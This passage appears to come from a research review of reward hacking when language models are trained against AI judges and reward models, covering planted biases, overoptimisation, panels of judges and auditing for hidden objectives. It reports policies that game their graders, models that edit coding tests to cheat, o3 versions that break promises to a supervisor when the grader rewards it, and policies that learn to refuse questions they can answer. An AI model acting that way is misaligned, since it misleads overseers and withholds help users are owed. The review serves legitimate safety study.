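| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| **Medical questions:** untrained | – | – | 42.8 | 10.3 |
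| No planted bias | – | – | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the odds that a weaker answer does, measured over the first 60 steps. If 10% of weaker answers contain self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 means about 5.6% of good ones do. In the table, biases with lower ratios generally took longer to exploit. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good answers, the clean part of the reward helps spread it.

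This is plausible, but their evidence comes from only six runs, and their follow-up partly contradicts it. They repeated the runs for the format bias in instruction-following and the word bias in medical answers, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 instead of 0.5. At both bonus sizes, the format bias had the higher odds ratio, yet training exploited it more than 180 steps later than the word bias. The two settings use different tasks, so the comparison isn't decisive, but something besides the odds ratio clearly matters too.

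One candidate is how hard the feature is to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it did so at least 95% of the time for words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the format. After onset, the format also spread much more slowly than the other features.

The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect. With the word bias in medical answers, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. With the format bias, the feature reached 30% of answers at about step 311 regardless of the bonus. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can make a small bonus count as much as a large one.

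On the test related to their training task, all six hacked policies scored 3.0 to 11.3 points lower than the policy trained without a planted bias. Two of the medical policies still scored slightly above the untrained model, so their rewards overstated a small real improvement.

Scores on the Arena-Hard benchmark, which also relies on a language-model judge, barely reflected the damage in four of the six cases. The self-praising instruction-following policy even scored two points higher than the one trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge favors the hacked style. Alternatively, the damage may have been limited to the training task, although scores on a separate writing benchmark also fell.

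### Triggers that training ignores

The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues offer a better test of whether it matters that a feature accompanies good answers, because a program supplied the correct rewards and the researchers ran far more policies. They looked for phrases of three tokens that the OLMo3-7B policy already wrote in 5% to 15% of its answers. For each phrase $t$, they calculated its conditional advantage:

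$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers containing the phrase, and $A^*$ is the advantage each answer would have if the checker made no errors. A positive value means that answers with the phrase are correct more often than others to the same question. The researchers then trained about 60 policies, each with a checker that accepted every answer containing one particular phrase. Four of them illustrate the range of outcomes:

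| Phrase that always earned a reward | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

With error-free rewards, accuracy reached about 90%. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its prompt and never solving the problem, because answers that already contained the phrase tended to do the same. Answers containing "to the result" were mostly real calculations, so the policy rewarded for that phrase kept calculating, but it stopped improving once every answer earned the reward.

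The result for "Let me verify" is surprising because the phrase became rarer even though it always earned a full reward. The policy may have learned arithmetic too quickly for the phrase to spread. The policy started at about 20% accuracy, so at first the phrase had a large advantage over the average answer. As accuracy rose, more answers earned the same reward without the phrase, and its advantage shrank. Egashira and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their other results and those of Lyu and colleagues.

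Accuracy collapsed only when the checker accepted the keyword "python" every time. When the checker accepted it 80% of the time, learning was much slower but didn't fail completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the keyword and learned almost normally. Exploiting a pattern that is rewarded half the time raises the average reward only while the policy is right less than half the time. The hard problems in Lyu and colleagues' runs would have kept accuracy low for longer, which may be why training there exploited patterns that were rewarded 61% of the time.

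Some policies never produce the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen policy never wrote "python" during training, so the same checker error did not harm it. Policies also had trouble exploiting a checker that accepted any answer whose length fell within a set range. They exploited it more easily when the range was wide or near 300 tokens, the length answers converged to anyway.

A checker with a lower initial false-positive rate can even do more damage. One checker accepted answers close to the correct number on either side, and another accepted close answers on only one side. The second made fewer errors at the start but did more damage, probably because it pushed the policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

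Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with an exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker every tenth step mostly restored accuracy where the faulty checker's errors had caused a plateau. When the trigger was "python", training still collapsed unless the exact checker graded every second step. Even when accuracy recovered, the trigger usually stayed in the answers, because the exact checker did not penalise correct answers for containing it.

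### Overoptimisation curves

The first careful measurements of this process used trained reward models rather than prompted judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the gold-judge method that Liu and colleagues later used. The gold judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the reward models trained on its choices had 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

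The researchers measured how far each policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy favours answers that used to be unlikely. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

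where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The score rises to a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4, for instance, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20, and by about 148 the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which puts the peak later and makes it higher. Larger policies gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence.

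Random errors alone can't easily produce this fall. If a reward is quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed, each extra point of reward brings on average

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of quality. With equal variances, half of any rise in reward is real, and quality never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that since their gold scores did fall, either the noise didn't fit these assumptions or the reward models also had other kinds of error.

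The curve's rise and fall is better established than its exact shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits preference optimisation without a reward model, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, so its curves include any biases GPT-4 has.

Gao and colleagues also found that more training data for the reward model delays the decline, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

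$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from a thousand to a million doubles $\log M$. The policy can then usefully move twice as far from its starting point in KL divergence, but the gain is only about 41% larger. The formula closely fitted the experiments, but these selected or reweighted existing answers instead of running reinforcement learning. It also assumes that the reward model's errors come from limited data. A prompted judge's bias towards, say, self-praise doesn't come from such a limit, so a developer can't use the formula to decide how far to train against that judge.

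### What a KL penalty does

Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. As in the calculation on self-preference, the policy that maximises this penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a biased judge adds 0.5 to the score of any answer with a certain pattern, and answers with and without it are otherwise equally good. The penalty then keeps the odds of the pattern from growing by more than a factor of $e^{0.5/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.1$, that factor is 148, and a pattern that starts in 2% of answers ends up in about 75%. With $\tau = 0.5$, it ends up in about 5%. A pattern that starts in one answer per million stays below 0.02% either way, so a penalty protects best against patterns that the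 policy hardly ever writes.

But a real improvement worth 0.5 points gets the same factor. The penalty restrains both because it depends only on how far the policy has moved, not on whether the judge was right.

Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A stronger KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the effect was much like stopping the run early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the small reward model's score, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warn that the result could be sensitive to their training settings.

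Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty. A penalty might have slowed the spread of the patterns the policy exploited, or kept the rarer ones from spreading, but it would also have held back whatever the policy was learning about mathematics.

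## Which of a judge's errors spread to new questions

A policy learns from the judge's verdicts on its training questions, but people then ask it other questions. A judge's error does more damage if it also changes the policy's answers to those new questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs that tested which errors do this.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". In each run, they trained the model with GRPO on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance was above one half. The graders included an answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5, five reference-free judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, and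 artificial graders whose errors the researchers had chosen.

The smaller judges output a probability that an answer is correct and accept it if the probability is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer almost everything. To teach them to abstain, Yue and Vance raised the threshold, in the strictest setting until a judge accepted only 35% of answers. A judge this strict has to reject many right answers too. If it accepts a share $A$ of all answers and a share $\rho$ of them is right, it must reject at least

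$$1 - \frac{A}{\rho}$$

of the right ones. On one set of questions, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a judge that accepted 35% had to reject at least 58% of the right answers, however much it knew. What depends on the judge is which right answers it rejects.

### Verdicts on single answers

When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy mostly learned to repeat that answer to that question. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on its rewards 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did, compared with 3 points more often on new questions.

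One of the artificial graders rewarded an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers, so there was no pattern to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but 35–36% of those to new questions, as expected by chance.

Correct verdicts on single answers hardly spread either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the untrained one. The rule samples 32 answers to every question and abstains where they agree least, as often as the trained policy does. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge saw a reference answer scored 1.0 above, but both differences could be due to chance. Training with a grader that knew the right answers corrected only about one more answer per hundred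 new questions. This makes sense because the reward can only reinforce answers that the policy already gives, and learning the capital of one country doesn't help the policy name the capital of another.

In Zhou's experiment, by contrast, a policy's wrong answers to new mathematics questions became more convincing to several judges. The length of the answers may explain the difference. Zhou's policy wrote out solutions, so it could learn a convincing way of writing and use it on any problem, whereas Yue and Vance's policies had at most 32 tokens and mostly answered in a few words.

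Their training also included a KL penalty. Without it, 22–94% of the answers to new questions changed, and Llama's accuracy fell by half in two runs with a lenient judge. The finding that rewarding wrong answers does little harm elsewhere therefore depends on the training method.

### Rejections of one kind of question

Errors did spread to new questions when a judge rejected correct answers across a whole kind of question. One of the question sets included 17 training questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama answered 12 of these correctly before training, but the Qwen judge, at its strictest setting, rejected 11 of the 12. It gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being correct as the capital of the Roman Republic but still rejected it, because this setting accepted only answers above 0.98.

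Yue and Vance then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones, none of them in the training data. Before training, Llama had correctly answered 187 of the former-state questions and all 65 of the present-day ones. After training, it refused to answer 98% of those 187 questions and about 1% of the present-day ones.

Strictness alone explains part of this loss. When the researchers used the answer key but rejected right answers at random, so that Llama abstained as often overall as it did with the strict judges, it refused about half of the former-state capitals it had known. They therefore tested the effect of the twelve verdicts directly. They copied a judge's rejections onto the training questions, removed the judge, and changed only the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers:

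| Source of the other rejections | Former-state answers rejected | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral judge, strict | 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| | 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| | 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| | 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Qwen judge, lenient | 0 of 12 | 5% | – |
| | 12 of 12 | 90% | – |

The last two columns give the share of unseen former-state capitals that the policy had known but now refused. In the lenient setting, the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, so the reward gave the policy little incentive to abstain in general. Llama refused 0%, 1% and 13% of these capitals in the three runs where the judge accepted all twelve answers, and 79%, 93% and 100% in the three where the judge rejected them. This is strong evidence that the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, although it comes from one policy and one category.

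The trained policy also treated former-state and present-day capitals more differently than its judge did. At the strictest setting, the OLMo judge accepted 16% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right, compared with 54% of the present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of the former-state capitals it had known and 5% of the present-day ones. The reward scheme may explain this difference. "I don't know" earns more on average than answering when the judge accepts 16% of answers, but slightly less when it accepts 54%. A policy that can tell the two kinds of question apart but can't predict individual verdicts therefore does best by always refusing the first kind and always answering the second.

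This can't be the whole explanation. In the strict setting, Llama refused 85% of the questions about former-state capitals after the grader had rejected only four of the twelve, even though answering the twelve would still have earned more than refusing. Yue and Vance also tried to predict the differences between judges from expected reward alone, but failed.

These results qualify the finding by Egashira and colleagues that systematic rejections of right answers do little harm. Their policies could avoid a rejection by changing the answer's language or format. If the judge instead rejects right answers to one kind of question, the policy can avoid a zero only by not answering, because it can't change the question.

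### What the policy still knows

To test whether Llama had forgotten the capitals, Yue and Vance prevented it from writing the first token of "I don't know". If it began to refuse in other words, they blocked those too. Llama then correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. For the Roman Empire, it said "Rome" before training, "I don't know" after training, and "Rome" again with refusals blocked.

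Refusals don't always conceal intact knowledge, though. In four runs on another set of questions, Qwen learned to say "I don't know" to everything. With refusals blocked, it was right on only 4% of new questions, compared with 26% before training.

### Why the averages hide the loss

The ordinary test set of 750 questions contained only 11 about capitals of former states that Llama could answer. Refusing all 11 would lower the share of right answers by 1.5 percentage points and raise the abstention rate by the same amount, changes that are easy to overlook. In the lenient experiment, the policies abstained on 6–8% of test questions whether or not they had stopped answering questions in this category. The average answer-key reward was 74.1 when the grader accepted the twelve answers and 71.4 when it rejected them.

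Strict judges also affected which answers the policies withheld more than how many they withheld. Policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same abstention rate.

After training with the lenient setting, Llama refused to name many of the former-state capitals it had known, on average 42% with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge. The setting still looks good by the usual measures, because Llama's true reward was 81–82 with either judge, nearly the same as with the default threshold, and it gave only a third as many wrong answers. The loss also varied widely between runs, from 10% to 68% with the Qwen judge, so a developer who trained only once could easily miss it.

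A developer can find such losses by counting refusals separately for each kind of question. Yue and Vance also recommend that, before training, developers have the judge score the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, and count the rejections for each kind of question. This check helped them find a second affected category, questions of the form "In what country is X?". After training with the strict judges, Llama refused to give 83% of the answers it had previously been sure of on new questions of this kind, compared with 42% after training with equally strict random rejections.

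The check has limits. In the lenient setting, the count hardly predicted which kinds of question Llama would refuse, and the judges did no more harm to country questions than random rejections did. The count also depends on how the developer groups the questions. Capital questions as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of the ten kinds examined with Llama, because most were about familiar countries, so a developer who didn't count the former states separately would have missed the problem. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss either, because they rejected many of the same answers.

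It isn't clear how often this happens outside short factual questions. Yue and Vance tried to set up a similar test with open-ended requests, some of them harmful, but didn't train a policy because the judges' wrongful rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories. In three smaller policies, rejections spread in the same way but more weakly.

### The form of an answer

Length and phrasing can spread because a policy can use them in answers to any question. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted right answers and also accepted most wrong answers of five words or more. The policies gave longer answers to new questions in all 8 runs. To compare this with other errors, the researchers divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

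| What the grader did | Share of the effect that spread |
|---|---|
| Rewarded an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejected right answers to an arbitrary half of the questions of every kind | 4% |
| Rewarded wrong answers that other judges rejected | 9% |
| Rejected right answers according to a strict judge's own doubts | 17–27% |
| Rewarded long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected most right answers to eight kinds of question | 77–87% |

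The errors at the bottom of the table follow a pattern that the policy can detect in the question or in its own answer. A real judge's uncertainty falls in the middle of the table, probably because it only partly follows such a pattern.

Policies learned the rewarded wrong answers mainly from repeated questions, so training on each question only once may prevent that problem. It may not stop policies from learning to avoid the kinds of answer that a strict judge rejects, which they learned about equally well from 3,840 questions used once and from 750 used about five times.

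A form that spreads isn't always harmful. With the OLMo judge, Llama began to answer one set of questions in full sentences, and it got about a third of the questions it used to miss right. In the worst case, which occurred in one of three runs, a small Granite policy trained without the KL penalty gave the same invented sentence in reply to 590 of 718 new questions, because its judge accepted that sentence. In a milder example from a deployed model, OpenAI's creature words spread well beyond the personality whose reward had favoured them.

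### Biases that the policy never trained on

A policy might also learn, more generally, to do whatever it believes the grader likes, and it could then exploit a bias that no reward had ever reinforced. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model to study this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

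The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, and answers about sports that ask for the user's favourite team. They then generated several answers to each prompt, scored each answer by the number of relevant biases it exploited, and trained the model on preference pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They held five biases out of this stage by removing every example in which a classifier found one of the five to be relevant or in use.

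The test used 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five held out and five from the training pairs. Preference training made the model exploit both groups more. The model had read about the held-out biases, but this training had never rewarded it for using them.

The result depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate only the high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out biases less than before. They suggest that the classifier had missed some examples where a held-out bias was relevant but unused, and that imitating these taught the model not to use it. Preference training depends on the contrast between two answers, and in these examples neither answer would have used the bias.

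A harder test used preferences that weren't in the documents. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which mentioned a preference of reward models, such as bullet points, and then asked about a different article. In the original experiment with a Claude Haiku model, training added 11 percentage points to the gap between how often the model followed a reward model's preference and how often it followed someone else's, such as an academic reviewer's. In Llama, the gap grew only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance.

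These experiments show that a model that has information about a grader's biases, and has learned to exploit some of them, may exploit the others without further reward. They don't show that ordinary training against a biased judge has this effect, because the researchers described the biases to the model and produced many of the training answers by telling it to maximise the reward model's score. An ordinary policy isn't given such descriptions, although its pretraining data probably includes some published research on judges' biases.

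Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied models that nobody had deliberately trained to please a grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. For each version, they fine-tuned one copy on synthetic documents to believe that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the company's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy to believe the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task.

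The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's behaviour therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, which suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency without teaching the model about biases. But the comparison comes from a single training run, and the documents describe an automated code grader, so the result may not apply to language-model judges.

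Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards for passing coding tests. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The researchers measured how far each model's coding style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it, but in Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15.

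## Stronger judges and panels of judges

Developers who find that a policy is exploiting its judge usually try a better judge or a panel of judges. A better judge makes fewer mistakes for the policy to exploit, and a panel can outvote a mistake that only one member makes. Both methods have reduced reward hacking in experiments, but neither reliably prevents it.

### Larger judges

Liu and colleagues ran the most controlled test of judge size. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on grades from a larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. All the smaller judges learned from the same gold judge, so differences between the runs should mainly reflect how well each one had learned to match its grades.

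The policies exploited even the largest of the judges that scored without reasoning first. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores generally peaked higher and fell later. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the fall.

A later and higher peak is still useful because a developer who stops training near it will usually get a better policy from a 14-billion-parameter judge than from a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the training judge's scores keep rising after the peak.

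Other studies found benefits from stronger judges. In a programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter verifier levelled off at a score of 0.704, while one trained with a 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 0.871. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a strong rubric judge gave much less undeserved credit than a weak one, though the policy trained with it still got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

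A stronger judge can also avoid the trade-off that Yue and Vance found with smaller judges, between rewarding wrong answers and rejecting right ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked at its default threshold and didn't need to be made stricter. On one set of new questions, Llama's true reward (recalculated with the correct answers and scaled to 100) was 84.2 with Sonnet as judge, compared with 81.7 with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge at its default threshold and 69.0 at its strictest. With Sonnet as judge, Llama did not refuse to name any of the former states' capitals it had known.

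A judge's accuracy before training only roughly predicts how well it will work as a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a far more accurate verifier that improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points, and a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models but trained better policies.

Changing the training method can sometimes replace a stronger judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge. The judge's score rose sharply, while accuracy on test questions peaked early. The researchers added gradient regularization, which discourages training from moving into regions where the reward changes steeply. This prevented the worst of the hacking and gave better final accuracy than a KL penalty. A weaker judge with gradient regularization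 matched the result of a stronger judge without it. The researchers warn that for some reward functions the method could even cause hacking.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues also trained judges that reason before scoring. The researchers first used distillation, training these judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its grades. They then used reinforcement learning to reward grades close to the gold judge's, which mainly reduced badly formatted verdicts.

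Policies trained with distilled judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters scored well with both the training judge and the gold judge. Their gold scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, and then much faster. With a distilled judge of 1.7 billion parameters, gold scores peaked higher than with the same-sized judge that didn't reason, but still fell afterwards.

To find out what made the difference, the researchers changed one part of the method at a time. The agreement figures below measure how closely each judge matched the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

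| Training judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Same pattern of hacking |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Same pattern of hacking |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Same pattern of hacking |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | More severe hacking than at medium effort |
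| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, below high effort on average |
| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Reasoning effort here means how much the judge writes before its verdict. The 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt. The rubrics improved an ordinary Qwen3-14B judge from 41.7 to 60.9, but they added only two points after fine-tuning and didn't stop the hacking.

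How often a judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers predicted very little about how well it worked as a training reward. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained on its scores hacked it. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge less often than either 14-billion-parameter version, but its policies got high gold scores.

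This isn't a strong argument for reasoning judges, because high gold scores didn't mean better answers. One of these policies, the Llama model trained with the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge, produced the unjustified refusals that the researchers found. The gold judge's prompt already included rules against such answers, and the researchers rewrote it several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still didn't detect it.

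The policy also did well in creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as judge. It scored 89.6% against a baseline of Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o4-mini (79.8%), but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Those scores are implausible for a model with 8 billion parameters, and its answers were also written to manipulate the judge.

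GPT-4.1 wasn't used in training, and the benchmark uses different prompts and pairwise judging, so the policy's methods also worked outside the setup it was trained on. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so they may share weaknesses that another company's judge wouldn't have. The two Qwen policies didn't match Llama's results on Arena-Hard, and the researchers suggest that the results depend on the starting model.

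Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits from learning the gold judge's reasoning as well as its grades. But the experiment also fits the explanation that distillation gave the small judges the gold judge's weaknesses, so whatever fooled a small judge fooled the gold judge too. In the formula for the gap between two judges, this would reduce $b_{\text{train}} - b_{\text{gold}}$ while leaving $b_{\text{train}}$ large. The judges without distillation would have had weaknesses the gold judge didn't share, so it could detect when a policy exploited them. Testing this explanation would require people, or a judge with different weaknesses, to grade the policies at each stage of training.

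### Early ensembles of reward models

Before prompted judges became a usual source of reward, researchers often proposed using several graders. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same preference data with different random seeds. A larger reward model acted as the gold judge and supplied the preference labels. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of these labels to imitate human disagreement.

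They compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$r = \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k) - \lambda\,\text{variance}(r_1, \dots, r_k)$$

Suppose four models give an answer 6 and a fifth overrates it at 9. The mean is 6.6, the lowest score is 6, and the penalised score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 5.9. If all five models overrate the answer at 9, all three methods give 9.

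When Coste and colleagues used the scores to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the lowest score and the penalised score both prevented any decline in gold scores. The plain mean did not prevent a decline when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalised score reduced the decline, and they prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

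Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found less benefit with preference data labelled by people. They also compared an ensemble of five reward models that shared the same pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning with an ensemble of five that were each pretrained separately. Summaries selected from a set of candidates beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time when selected by a single reward model, 87.3% with the shared-pretraining ensemble and 90.0% with the separate-pretraining ensemble.

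Training still exploited errors shared by the ensemble's members. About 8% of the answers in the assistant data used a list format, but after training with the ensemble of separately pretrained models, roughly half of the policy's answers did. In a summarisation task, the ensemble led the policy to write summaries twice as long. The researchers suggest that training had moved the policy's outputs far from the reward models' training data, and that the models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction there.

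The source of the labels may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues treated one reward model, the gold judge, as the truth and trained the ensemble on its choices. If the gold judge gave long answers higher scores, their measure would not count the same preference in the ensemble as an error. Their result is therefore good evidence that ensembles reduce errors caused by noisy labels and random seeds, but weaker evidence about biases the ensemble shares with the gold judge.

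### Why nine judges can be worth two

Judges from different companies may not be independent enough to avoid this problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

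The number of effective votes comes from a formula used in survey statistics. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\phi$, it is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges give nine effective votes if their errors are uncorrelated, but only one if they always make the same mistakes. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, which gives $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or about 2.2 effective votes. The first five judges already provide about 2.0, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

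Suppose a panel decides by majority vote, and each judge accepts 20% of wrong answers. On 40% of these answers, all the judges give one shared verdict, and on the other 60% they judge independently. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.4.

| Judges | Wrong answers accepted, independent errors | Wrong answers accepted, correlation of 0.4 | Effective votes at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
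| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 14.2% | 1.7 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 9.2% | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 8.0% | 2.5 |

The correlated panel still cuts the error rate by more than half. But it accepts 8% of wrong answers however many judges vote, because the shared verdict applies to 40% of the answers and is wrong 20% of the time.

The majority vote of Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the items, far below the 94% predicted for independent judges with the same individual error rates. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On a second dataset with the same task, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Finding the best judge requires correct labels, though, and a panel can still do better than a poorly chosen judge. Panels did better in earlier work, but Kohli notes that this work compared them with the average judge.

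Agreement among the judges was also less reliable than it seemed. All nine gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges had made their errors independently, only about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Ambiguous items are unlikely to explain most of the correlation between the models' errors. When people disagree about an item, the nine models may share a reasonable reading that loses the human vote, and the study counts this as a shared error. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and each pair has a fixed correct choice, it had 2.0. By the same formula, ten labels from people were worth four to six votes, although this estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

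Choosing judges from different companies helped surprisingly little. The correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes.

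### Panels under training

A fixed test may understate one benefit of a panel. If a single judge overrates answers that contain a certain phrase, the policy can earn a reward just by using that phrase. On a panel of nine, the other eight judges can outvote the one with that bias, so the policy has to find something that a majority overrates, which is harder and may take longer.

The figures in the example, including the 8% error rate, hold only for a fixed mix of answers, so they stop applying once the policy finds such a pattern. If the judges' shared errors depend on a feature that the policy can produce, training will make that feature more common, and the panel will accept a growing share of wrong answers. In one run, Zhou's ensemble of three judges accepted 55% of a trained policy's wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. If the judges share a tendency to reject right answers,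 as in the majority vote that Yue and Vance tested, the panel can train the policy to withhold answers it could get right.

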